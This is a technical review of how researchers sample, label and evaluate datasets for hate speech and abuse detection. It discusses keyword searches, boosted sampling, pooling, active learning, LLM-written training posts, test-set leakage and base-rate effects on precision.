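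A reply to McDermott and colleagues on the science blog Blopig accepts that the precision-recall area is biased as a target for optimisation but defends it for evaluation. That seems right for abuse detection if the test set has a realistic base rate and everyone computes the score on the same posts. ROC AUC is better for comparing results across test sets with different base rates, as long as the posts are of similar kinds. Neither area can replace the recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold, which readers can use to work out precision at their own stream's base rate.

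*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical competition in which eleven teams entered systems to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The systems were scored with 100 harmless images for every image with a lesion, using ROC AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and precision at the threshold that catches 90% of lesions. Several systems separated the two kinds of image well, but precision was low for most of them.

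By the formula, a detector with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of at most 0.9% at that ratio for half of its flags to be right. The limit is 0.26% at a base rate of 0.29%, the Twitter average under the platform's own narrower definition of hate, and 0.14% at the Nigerian rate of 0.16%. The Wikipedia detector wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments and caught only 63% of attacks.

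## How do researchers collect enough abusive posts?

Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.16% of tweets in Nigeria were hateful. At that rate, a researcher who wants 1,000 hateful posts from a random sample has to label about 625,000. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports a cost of about $5,000 to have three crowdworkers label each of 9,667 tweets. At that price, about 52 cents a tweet, labeling 625,000 would cost roughly $320,000, nearly all of it spent on posts that are not hateful.

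Few research groups can afford to label a random sample large enough to contain many abusive posts, so most build enriched samples by looking where they expect to find abuse. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the posts were abusive. In two datasets from gaming forums, whose creator had not selected for abuse, about 1% of the posts were abusive.

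Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, counted how the creators of 135 datasets had chosen their posts:

| Way of choosing posts | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Search for keywords or hashtags | 73 |
| Posts sent to chosen accounts, pages or forums | 26 |
| Posts written by chosen users | 25 |
| Posts written specially for the dataset | 10 |
| Scores from an existing model | 7 |

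The rows overlap, because 47 of the datasets combine several methods.

### Keywords and lexicons

According to Vidgen and Derczynski, three datasets dominate the field. Two come from keyword searches on Twitter, and the third is the Wikipedia dataset of Wulczyn and colleagues. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy first searched by hand for common slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results, they identified terms that appeared often in hateful tweets and a few users who posted many such tweets. They then ran 17 terms through Twitter's search tool over two months and retrieved 136,052 English tweets.

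The researchers labelled 16,914 of the tweets they had collected and had a second annotator review the labels. They classed 3,383 tweets as sexist and 1,972 as racist, together 32% of the total. The paper does not explain how they picked the 16,914, so readers cannot work out how likely a given tweet was to be included.

Several of the 17 search terms are not slurs. They include "immigrant", "notallmen" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy wanted harmless tweets that used the same words as the hateful ones, so that a detector could not succeed by spotting the words alone. They also left the classes unbalanced to keep the data as realistic as possible. Even so, 32% of the tweets in their dataset are hateful, about a hundred times the rate since measured on Twitter.

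Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used a much longer list, the public Hatebase lexicon of words and phrases that internet users have reported as hate speech. They searched Twitter for its terms, found 33,458 users who had tweeted them, and downloaded those users' available timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then drew 25,000 at random from the tweets that contained a Hatebase term and had at least three crowdworkers label each one.

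Only 5% of the labelled tweets were hateful by majority vote, and 1.3% by unanimous vote. Another 76% were offensive but not hateful. A lexicon search is therefore very good at finding rude language but fairly poor at finding hate, partly because people use many of the listed words with friends or in song lyrics. Some entries, such as "bird" and "charlie", are usually harmless. Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers who have to use a lexicon choose a short, precise one over a long one. This would raise the share of hate but miss more of the hateful tweets that use other words.

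Comments that match a few very common keywords can also make up most of a keyword sample. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled for how people talk about gender, avoids this by taking at most 20 comments per keyword.

### Pages, topics and users

Researchers can collect posts from sources that attract abuse instead of searching for words. These might be the replies to a politician's account, the comments on a particular Facebook page, or posts from a period when a divisive subject was in the news. This catches abuse that contains none of the search words, but the share of abuse in the sample depends on the source they choose.

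Even a promising source can yield few abusive posts, as a German example shows. GermEval is a series of shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build detectors for the same data. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes a dataset of tweets from the network around a right-wing extremist group, collected between December 2014 and July 2016. The researchers selected 11,551 of more than 800,000 tweets by taking 54 posts and the comments on them. A team of 88 annotators labeled the tweets, with four annotators for each tweet.

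One of the three tasks was to find tweets that call for violence, threaten it, glorify it or play it down. These were 5.67% of the tweets on which most annotators agreed. Another task involved tweets that express a wish to overthrow the state by force, which were only 29 of 9,307, or 0.3%. The rarest class in an extremist network was about as rare as hate is on Twitter generally. Felser and colleagues added to the rare classes with tweets from existing German hate speech datasets, 185 for the violence task and 1,341 for the overthrow task. With the 185 added, the share of violent tweets works out to about 7%.

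The other option is to collect posts from people known to write abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues sampled comments from blocked Wikipedia users, and 16.9% were attacks. The method works best where sanctions are public. Waseem and Hovy used a less formal version of it with prolific users, and all 1,972 of their racist tweets came from nine accounts.

Some researchers use comments that a platform's moderators have already labelled. Wang and colleagues' survey covers seven datasets with millions of entries, and six of them contain every comment from a site together with the moderators' decision to keep or remove it. Researchers don't need to enrich such a collection, because they don't have to label the comments themselves. But moderators also remove spam and sexual material, so "removed" is broader than "abusive", and abuse that the moderators missed is labelled harmless.

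### Boosted random sampling

Founta and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a smaller, enriched sample to a large random one. They used a sentiment analysis program to score the polarity of each tweet in their collection from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and counted how many of the tweet's words appeared in either of two lists of offensive terms, one of them Hatebase.

A tweet qualified for the boosted sample if its sentiment polarity was below −0.7 and it contained at least one offensive word. Requiring both helps exclude cheerful swearing and strongly negative but harmless tweets, such as complaints about the weather. The final dataset had about 10,000 boosted tweets and 70,000 random ones, so about 12.5% of it was boosted.

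To measure the effect of boosting, Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones. On the plainest reading of the paper, abusive and hateful labels made up about 4% of the annotations in the random part and almost half in the boosted part. Those shares would imply about 10% for the whole dataset, but the actual figure was almost 20%. The numbers are consistent if the 4% and the "almost half" are both shares of the combined 20,000 tweets. In that case the true shares are about 8% of the random part and close to 90% of the boosted part, which gives 18% for the whole dataset.

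On both readings, abuse was more than ten times as common in the boosted part as in the random part. A figure near 90% is plausible because the merged "abusive" label was broad and every boosted tweet contained an offensive word.

Only the 70,000 random tweets in the mixture are unbiased, though Founta and colleagues describe the whole dataset that way. The design still has an advantage over a pure keyword search, because the random tweets can contain abuse that no word list would find.

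### Pooling

Rahman and colleagues borrowed their method from research on search engines, which has a similar problem. To test a search engine, someone has to judge which documents are relevant to a query, but nobody can read millions of documents and only a few are relevant. For nearly 30 years, the organisers of TREC, an American series of search engine evaluations, have solved this by pooling. They run many search systems on the same query and have judges read only the documents those systems rank highly.

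For hate speech, the documents are tweets and the search systems are hate speech detectors. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Collect a large random sample of tweets, with no keyword filter.
2. Train every available type of classifier on every available hate speech dataset. Rahman and colleagues had five classifiers, from logistic regression to the neural language model BERT, and five datasets, including those of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues. This gives 25 trained models.
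3. Have each model score every tweet in the random sample.
4. Put a tweet in the pool if any of the models scores it above a threshold.
5. Draw tweets at random from the pool until the labelling budget runs out.

Rahman and colleagues tried labelling only the tweets with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be hateful, and found a narrower range of hate than exists on Twitter. A lower threshold lets more varied tweets into the pool, but also more harmless ones.

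The researchers labelled 4,999 pooled tweets in the final round and dropped 274 where an annotator's answers contradicted each other. Hateful tweets made up 14.1% of the tweets. The table compares pooling with other ways of collecting tweets, using a price of 52 cents per tweet for each.

| Source of the tweets | Share hateful | Labels needed for 1,000 hateful tweets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from Nigeria | 0.16% | 625,000 | $320,000 |
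| Random sample plus boosted sample | 5.0% | 20,200 | $10,400 |
| Tweets with a Hatebase term | 5% | 20,000 | $10,300 |
| Pooling | 14.1% | 7,100 | $3,700 |
| Search for 17 chosen terms | 32% | 3,200 | $1,600 |

The studies define hate differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The pooling figure relies on a broad definition. The paper's two examples of hateful tweets that contain no listed hate word are both jibes at American political camps, which Twitter's policy did not protect. The labels are also noisy. Annotators agreed on 72% of decisions, but Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. Rahman and colleagues point out that kappa can be very low when one class is rare, even if raw agreement is high.

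#### Relative coverage

A high share of hate is easy to get by searching for the worst slurs, so Rahman and colleagues also measured how much of the hate in a dataset lies outside a standard list of hate words. They call this relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful posts without a listed word) / (hateful posts with a listed word)

The pooled dataset scored 14.6%, meaning it had 14.6 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. Tweets without a listed word made up 12.7% of all its hateful tweets. The best earlier dataset, from Founta and colleagues, scored 10.4%, which corresponds to a share of 9.4%.

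The name "coverage" is a little misleading, because the metric doesn't show how much of the hate on Twitter a dataset has captured. Estimating that would require the relative coverage of a large random sample.

The gap between the two datasets is wider per labelled tweet than the gap in their scores. Pooling found about 18 hateful tweets without a listed word per 1,000 labelled, while the mixture of random and boosted tweets yielded about five. Nearly all of the five must have come from the random part, because Founta and colleagues required boosted tweets to contain an offensive word, and Rahman and colleagues used the same two word lists for their measure.

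Rahman and colleagues give the keyword datasets a relative coverage of 0%, reasoning that every tweet in them matched a word on a list of hate words. This is true of a dataset collected with that list, but doubtful for Waseem and Hovy's, because a sexist tweet found by searching for the name of a cooking show may not contain any listed word.

Pooling also depends indirectly on keywords. The models learned from datasets that other researchers had mostly collected by keyword, and they tend to give high scores to posts containing words from those datasets. In the pooled test data, 637 of 946 tweets contained a listed word, although nobody had filtered for one. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on earlier datasets as an important limitation.

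A simpler method related to pooling selects posts using the scores of a single model. *ParsHate* (2026) used a classifier built on the language model Llama 3 to score an archive of about 47 million Persian tweets for hate. The dataset contains 1,000 tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022, chosen to cover different levels of the score. The scores were used only to select tweets, not to label them.

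### Active learning

Pooling needs earlier datasets to train on, and many languages have none. Active learning needs only a handful of examples to start, because it trains a classifier during the labelling and uses it to choose which posts to label next. In Rahman and colleagues' version, annotators can write the first examples themselves or find them by searching. A simple classifier trains on these and scores all the unlabelled posts. The annotators label the post it selects, the classifier trains again with the new label, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.

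The main choice is which post to label next. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, is to pick the post whose probability of being hateful is closest to 50%, because labelling that post should improve the classifier most. The alternative, continuous active learning, is to pick the post with the highest probability. Rahman and colleagues favour the second rule for rare classes, because the classifier needs as many hateful examples as possible. Harmless posts picked by mistake are still informative, because their high scores make them hard cases.

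They tested both rules on their pooled tweets, starting from five hateful and five harmless ones. The tweets were already labelled, so they could simulate the process and count what each rule would have found. Continuous active learning did better than uncertainty sampling, especially when few tweets could be labelled, and both beat random selection. With the best set-up, labelling half of the tweets would have found about 80% of the hateful ones, compared with 50% for random selection. That is about 530 hateful tweets from about 2,360 labels, a yield of 23%.

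They also report an F1 of at least 0.9 at that point, but this score counts the human labels for half the tweets as correct answers and uses the classifier's predictions only for the other half.

The experiment used a pool in which one tweet in seven was hateful. Rahman and colleagues expect active learning to do even better on the full random collection, where it would have more tweets to choose from. They may be right, but perhaps only three tweets in a thousand there are hateful, so a classifier with ten training examples could find very few in the early rounds.

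Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested active learning at a more realistic base rate of about 1%. To see what happens when the seeds cover only part of the target class, as seeds from a keyword search will, they started with seed sets that left out known subgroups. They compared random sampling with eight active learning strategies and measured how many posts from those subgroups the resulting classifiers caught.

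On news articles, almost every strategy recovered the missing subgroup. On hate speech, strategies based on uncertainty recovered less of the missing subgroups than random sampling. The exception was discriminative active learning, which looks for posts unlike those already labelled. It recovered 55% of the missing subgroups without a significant loss of F1. A team that looked only at overall F1 would not have noticed the difference between the strategies.

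Active learning has had little influence on published datasets so far. Wang and colleagues mention only one among their 135 datasets that used something like it.

### Posts written for the purpose

Researchers can also have people write abusive posts instead of searching for them. Vidgen and Derczynski describe three datasets of hateful posts written by experts in countering hate speech, so 100% of the content is abusive. In another study, schoolchildren in a classroom exercise acted out a case of cyberbullying by message, each in an assigned role. Posts written for research are easier to share than real ones because no platform's terms of service apply and no real user's words are exposed. They can also cover kinds of abuse that a search would rarely find. However, they reflect what their writers think abuse looks like, and they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

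Researchers now use language models to write some of these posts. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four tasks of that year's GermEval, which again used tweets from a right-wing extremist network. The training data contained only 27 tweets that glorified violence and 53 that called for overthrowing the state, out of about 16,000 for each task. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the definitions of all the classes and five real examples of each, and had it write 2,634 more tweets for the rare classes.

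Steigerwald and colleagues had the model generate enough tweets to bring each class up to 1,000, but never more than three times the number of real ones, so at least a quarter of every class stayed real. They added 81 artificial tweets to the 27 real ones glorifying violence. The violence classes together rose from 3.2% to 11.5% of the training data. The researchers used the artificial tweets only for training and measured their results on tweets that people had written and labelled.

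### How test sets are drawn

Most researchers enrich a sample so that a detector has enough abuse to learn from, and they usually test the detector on the same kind of sample. Waseem and Hovy used cross-validation, as did Davidson and colleagues. This method splits one labelled dataset into parts, then repeatedly trains on most of them and tests on the rest, changing the test parts each time. Rahman and colleagues set aside a fifth of their pooled tweets for testing and kept the share of hateful tweets the same in both portions.

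Shared tasks also tend to draw their test sets from data enriched with abusive posts. For GermEval 2025, Felser and colleagues added tweets from hate speech datasets to the rare classes, then split the data 70:30 into training and test sets, keeping each class's share the same in both. The test set therefore included some of the added tweets, and its class mix reflected the organisers' additions.

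The 2026 edition seems to have followed the same pattern. Its organisers kept the test labels hidden, but Steigerwald and colleagues discarded any system that found far fewer harmless tweets in the test set than they expected from the training data, which makes sense only if the two sets have a similar class mix. On the task about attacks on the state, their best system scored a macro-F1 of 71.66 in cross-validation and 71.63 on the hidden test set, as expected if both sets came from the same source.

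GermEval (2021) included a task on toxic comments in which the test comments came from discussions of different shows than the training comments. The organisers meant this to be more realistic and to stop detectors from relying on the topic. It is a harder test than a random split, but it does not make abuse as rare as it is on a whole platform.

*GENDIS* goes further and includes a random sample in the dataset. For each country, it has 1,500 comments from the keyword search, 1,500 drawn at random from the whole collection, and 200 that match no keyword. Only the 1,500 random comments are used to estimate how common gender-related speech is, and they also allow detectors to be tested under realistic conditions. However, the evaluation uses all three groups, so a single overall score would still come mostly from comments outside the random group. The random group is also too small for a much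 rarer target. At the Twitter average of 0.29%, 1,500 random posts would contain about four hateful ones.

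## What does an enriched sample distort?

Enrichment usually changes both recall and the false positive rate, because searching for slurs or following quarrelsome users alters which abusive and which harmless posts end up in the sample. A team that measures these rates on an enriched test set and combines them with the real base rate from another source will calculate precision correctly only if both rates are the same in the real stream.

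### Six datasets and one classifier

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) merged the labels of six English datasets into "abuse" and "no abuse", then ran the text classifier FastText on each. Three of the datasets began as random samples, to which their creators added abuse: the Wikipedia comments (in a version extended for a Kaggle competition), the tweets of Founta and colleagues, and a small collection by Razavi and colleagues. The other three cover topics their creators chose: Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Facebook comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, and posts from several sites collected by Warner and Hirschberg.

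They scored the classifier on each dataset by cross-validation, then trained it on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The scores are macro-F1 from 0 to 100, and the last column is the average over the other five datasets.

| Dataset | Abusive | Abusive posts with a listed abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (random, boosted) | 9.6% | 77% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
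| Founta (random, boosted) | 14.1% | 76% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (random, boosted) | 31.9% | 65% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (chosen topics) | 14.3% | 51% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (chosen topics) | 35.3% | 44% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (chosen topics) | 58.1% | 33% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Every classifier scored lower on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. Classifiers trained on datasets with less explicit abuse also scored lower on their own data, which makes sense because sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to learn than insults. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the exception. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain a listed word, yet its classifier scored 80.5 on it. That classifier lost 22 points on other data, the largest drop of the six.

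Two classifiers did almost as well on a different platform as on their own, an encouraging result that the averages don't show. One trained on the Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on the tweets of Founta and colleagues, and one trained on those tweets scored 84.7 on the Wikipedia comments. But the Facebook comments, a topic sample, had the smallest average drop, so the difference between the two kinds of sampling is less clear than the first column of scores suggests.

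### Football words

To find out why abuse looked so easy to detect in Waseem and Hovy's data, Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abusive tweets. In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten are swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, they include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Waseem and Hovy's data contains many tweets about whether women are fit to commentate on football, most of them sexist, and hardly any ordinary tweets about football. A classifier can do well on it by treating mentions of sport as a sign of abuse.

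The team then ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. So at least 325 of the 350 flags were wrong, and precision was at most about 7%.

Correcting for the base rate would not have predicted how many harmless football tweets the classifier flagged. On its own dataset, it labelled on average 80% of each class correctly. Suppose that means it flagged 80% of abusive tweets and 20% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 5%, the formula then predicts that it will flag 23% of the football tweets, with a precision of 17%. But it flagged at least 68% of the harmless ones, because the enriched sample lacked harmless tweets about football.

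The researchers also repeated the cross-validation after removing words from the dataset. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 without 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, and to 76.3 without the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find the tweets. Some search terms were associated with abusive tweets ("WomenAgainstFeminism") and others with non-abusive ones ("gamergate"), so the labels were correlated with how the tweets were found. The true effect is probably larger than six points, since the team looked for topic words only among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset.

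The other topic samples had similar quirks. "Hollywood" was a strong sign of abuse in Warner and Hirschberg's data, which contain many posts about supposed Jewish control of the media, and common Arabic first names were a strong sign of abuse in the Facebook data. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that a classifier built on a large language model still tends to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

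### A few prolific authors

Waseem and Hovy also collected tweets from users who posted a lot of hate. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Together, these three wrote about three-quarters of the abusive tweets in the dataset. If tweets by the same person are in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's style or favourite subject.

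Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that two accounts had written 65% of the dataset's hateful tweets that were still online in late 2018. They calculated that a classifier would reach an F1 of 87 by labelling one account's tweets racist, the other's sexist and everyone else's harmless. The shares they report imply about 88 for micro-F1 and 84 for macro-F1, which are still high scores for a classifier that ignores what the tweets say.

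They then split the data so that no user's tweets were in both parts, and retested two neural network detectors that had been among the best published. The detectors' macro-F1 scores were 43.9 and 34.9, and they found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Their F1 scores for the hateful class were 23.5 and 6.7. Flagging every tweet would have scored about 69, because slightly over half of the test tweets were hateful, judging by the precision and recall in the paper. The test was severe because nearly all the racist tweets came from one account, which had to be on one side of the split. But the results show that the original scores depended on having the same authors in both the training and test data.

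#### Mistakes in validation

Errors in how the original researchers had tested the two detectors also caused part of the fall. The published scores were about 93 and 94, and Arango and colleagues traced much of that performance to these errors.

The first detector, from 2017, turned words into lists of numbers that a second program used to classify tweets. Its developers had derived those numbers from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues derived them from the training tweets only, macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

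The developers of the second detector, from 2018, tripled every hateful tweet to even out the classes. But they did this before splitting the data, which put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. Tripling only the training tweets cut macro-F1 from 94.5 to 79.6. Arango and colleagues calculate that with 15% of the data held out for testing, 38% of hateful tweets would have copies in both sets. This understates the leak, because about 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set would also be in the training data. Each has two other copies, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%.

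Errors like these would also inflate scores on a random sample, so enrichment doesn't cause them, though researchers are tempted to copy posts because abuse is rare. The overlap between users, however, comes from enriching a dataset by collecting posts from a few people.

#### Limiting tweets per user

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues. They trained both detectors on the result and tested them on a different set of 9,000 tweets about women and immigrants, 42% of them hateful. F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 for one detector and 62.3 for the other, although the new training set had half as many tweets.

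The improvement is smaller than it looks. Flagging every tweet in that test set would score 59, so one detector was below that baseline and the other barely above it. Much of the gain came from flagging far more tweets, both hateful and harmless, and macro-F1 rose only from about 47 to 51.6 and 54.1 for the two detectors. Adding hateful tweets from a second source without its harmless ones may also have created a new shortcut, because a detector could label a tweet hateful from any sign that it came from that source.

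### Sampling strategy or source of the text

The six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differ in platform and labelling as well as in sampling, so the gaps between them could have several causes. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated two of these causes by applying different sampling strategies to the same collection. They used the extended Wikipedia dataset and 1.8 million posts from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. From each they drew samples of 20,000 posts, either at random or by searching for words on contentious topics, such as "immigration" and "feminism". From Civil Comments, they also drew samples of only posts that mentioned Trump. They trained and tested a classifier on each kind of sample.

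| Sample | Abusive | Recall | F1 for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random subset | 9.5% | 53% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia, many topics | 6.2% | 39% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, random subset | 8.1% | 23% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments, many topics | 9.3% | 18% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments, "Trump" only | 13.6% | 27% | 38.9 |

Sampling by topic lowered detection scores by 14 points on one platform and 5 on the other. Most of the Wikipedia gap comes from the posts themselves rather than the lower share of abuse, because putting the random subset's error rates into the precision formula at a base rate of 6.2% still gives an F1 of about 63. But with random subsets, moving from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowered the score by 32 points, far more than changing the sampling strategy did. The narrowest topic sample also scored higher than the random one. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text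 matters more than the sampling strategy.

This weakens one part of Wiegand and colleagues' argument. The lower scores on their three topic samples could be due to the platforms or the labels, so nobody can tell from that comparison how much sampling contributed. Their measure of explicit abuse is also doubtful. When Razo and Kübler applied the same word list to a Wikipedia subset, it matched 91% of the abusive posts but also 77% of the harmless ones.

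A change of platform cannot explain the results from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The football tweets that set off false alarms came from Twitter, like the training data, and the results on topic-word removal and prolific authors did not involve a change of platform either. Razo and Kübler always trained and tested on the same kind of sample, so their scores measure how hard each kind is and leave open whether a score on one carries over to another. Both of their collections were already labelled, and the Wikipedia one had been enriched before labelling, so its "random" subsets were not random samples of Wikipedia.

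A more recent paper, *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025), tests classifiers across samples from the same platform. It uses a dataset whose creators collected tweets by searching for one sentence pattern, in which the name of a group is the subject of a verb with a negative meaning. Three simple classifiers trained on these tweets had macro-F1 scores between 70.6 and 74.3 on the same data, but between 51.3 and 58.6 on tweets with more varied sentences.

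The second set also covered more groups, but restricting it to the groups in the first raised the best score only to 65.3. Different people had labelled the two sets, which may explain some of the remaining gap. When the researchers added a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data, two of the three classifiers recovered to about 71, so the varied tweets were not simply harder.

Random sampling does not remove topic bias if the sample comes from a different platform than the one where the classifier will be used. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted the extended Wikipedia comments by topic and found that 54% were about matters such as editing, deleting and citing articles, which are common on Wikipedia but rare elsewhere. Leaving the harmless comments on these topics out of the training data slightly improved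 a classifier on every class of tweets they tried. It found 67% of hateful tweets instead of 62%, and correctly classified 97% of harmless ones instead of 96%. Its score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 89, so a test there could not have shown which classifier was better on Twitter.

### Errors in both directions

Enriched samples can make detectors look better than they are, as Waseem and Hovy's data do, but a keyword sample can also distort recall and precision in opposite directions. It leaves out abuse that contains none of the search words, which is harder to detect, so recall looks too high. It also fills the harmless class with posts that contain slurs or swear words, which are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary posts are, so the false positive rate looks too high, which lowers measured precision.

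Rahman and colleagues measured both effects on the test portion of their pooled dataset, which they split by whether a tweet contained a listed hate word. The figures are for a detector based on the language model BERT.

| | With a listed word | Without a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 119 | 15 |
| Share of them flagged | 55% | 27% |
| Harmless tweets | 518 | 294 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 17% | 4% |

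Only 15 hateful tweets had no listed word, and the detector found four of them. The true recall for such tweets could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, so that column is weak evidence. Two other detectors found only one and two of the same 15. The gap for harmless tweets is based on much larger numbers.

An invented example shows how this affects a base-rate correction. Suppose 0.29% of tweets in a stream are hateful, 40% of those contain no listed word, and 5% of harmless tweets do contain one. Testing the BERT detector only on tweets with listed words would give a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 17%, from which the formula would predict a precision of 0.9%. On the stream's actual mix of tweets, recall is 43% and the false positive rate is 4.4%, for a precision of 2.8%. The test on listed words therefore overstates recall and leads to a precision estimate about a third of the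 correct value. Ordinary tweets are probably easier to classify than the pooled ones, since at least one model had rated each pooled tweet as likely hateful.

Other studies have found the same two errors. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier correctly labeled 96% of harmless tweets as harmless, but only 26% of the very few in a topic made up of profanity. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) reports that a model tested on live Facebook posts flagged harmless posts containing words from hate lexicons and missed hateful posts that contained none. Keywords that aren't slurs can also cause difficulty. *A Web of Hate* (2017) points out that support groups and the people who hate their members often discuss the same subjects, so a keyword search returns posts from both.

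Whether an enriched sample overstates precision therefore depends on its harmless posts. If they are about different subjects from the abusive ones, as in Waseem and Hovy's data, the detector can tell the two apart by subject, and precision looks too high. If they share the vocabulary of abuse, precision looks too low. An F1 score combines the error in precision with the error in recall, and the two may partly cancel out.

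### What enriched tests are good for

A random sample shows how often a detector is wrong in one stream, but finding where it fails requires an enriched test, because a random sample contains too few examples of any particular kind of abuse. Suppose threats make up 5% of hateful tweets. At a base rate of 0.29% for hateful tweets, a researcher would have to label almost a million random tweets to find 140 threats.

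Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own examples for *HateCheck*. They borrowed the idea of functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one ability of a program at a time by giving it inputs with known correct outputs. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They identified 59 candidate abilities and kept 29 that a single English text can test and for which people broadly agree on the right answer. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

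Of the 29 tests, 18 cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs, hateful questions and words misspelled to evade filters. The other 11 cover harmless posts that resemble hate. Each harmless example is a small change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The harmless posts include people reclaiming a slur, abuse aimed at objects, statements like "No Muslim deserves to die", and posts that quote hate in order to condemn it. Hard harmless posts like these spoil a keyword sample, but they are useful here because a detector that merely looks for bad words or group names will fail on many of them, and its developers can see from the pattern of failures what to fix.

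Most of the examples come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, so every group gets the same sentences. Five trained annotators checked each example. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team discarded the whole template, which left 3,728 examples. The tests are in English, but *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the same design to languages of Southeast Asia.

The templates allow a comparison that no random sample does. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models also had to give reasons for their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates where the model with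 the larger gap missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet cited group membership when the same sentence was about another group. In a random sample, a gap like this could simply mean that people write differently about women.

HateCheck's overall score is a poor estimate of performance in use. Its creators decided how many examples each test would have, and 69% of the examples are hateful, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 81. The results are best read test by test. Even then, Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only that one particular weakness is absent, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside testing on real posts.

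## How do detectors score on random samples?

Few researchers have tested detectors on random samples of posts, because labelling enough posts is expensive. The two main studies that did are NaijaHate, which covers Nigerian Twitter, and HateDay, which covers eight languages and four countries.

NaijaHate and HateDay both report much lower average precision on random tweets than on the usual test sets. It fell from 0.74 to 0.21 in NaijaHate, and from 0.40 on academic datasets to 0.09 in HateDay. Average precision falls with the base rate even when a detector's error rates stay the same, so these drops alone do not show that random tweets are harder to classify.

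### NaijaHate

From their 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues drew two random sets of 100 million, one for training and one for testing. They then labelled four much smaller samples:

| Sample | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful tweets with none of the search keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Top-scored | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
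| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

The keyword sample came from a search for 89 words associated with hate and 45 words for communities that are often its targets, such as Fulani herdsmen. For the active-learning sample, the team trained a classifier on the keyword sample, ran it on the 100 million training tweets and labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth. They added these to the training data and repeated the cycle 25 times. For the top-scored sample, a form of pooling, ten trained detectors each scored the 100 million test tweets, and the team labelled 200 of each detector's high-scoring tweets.

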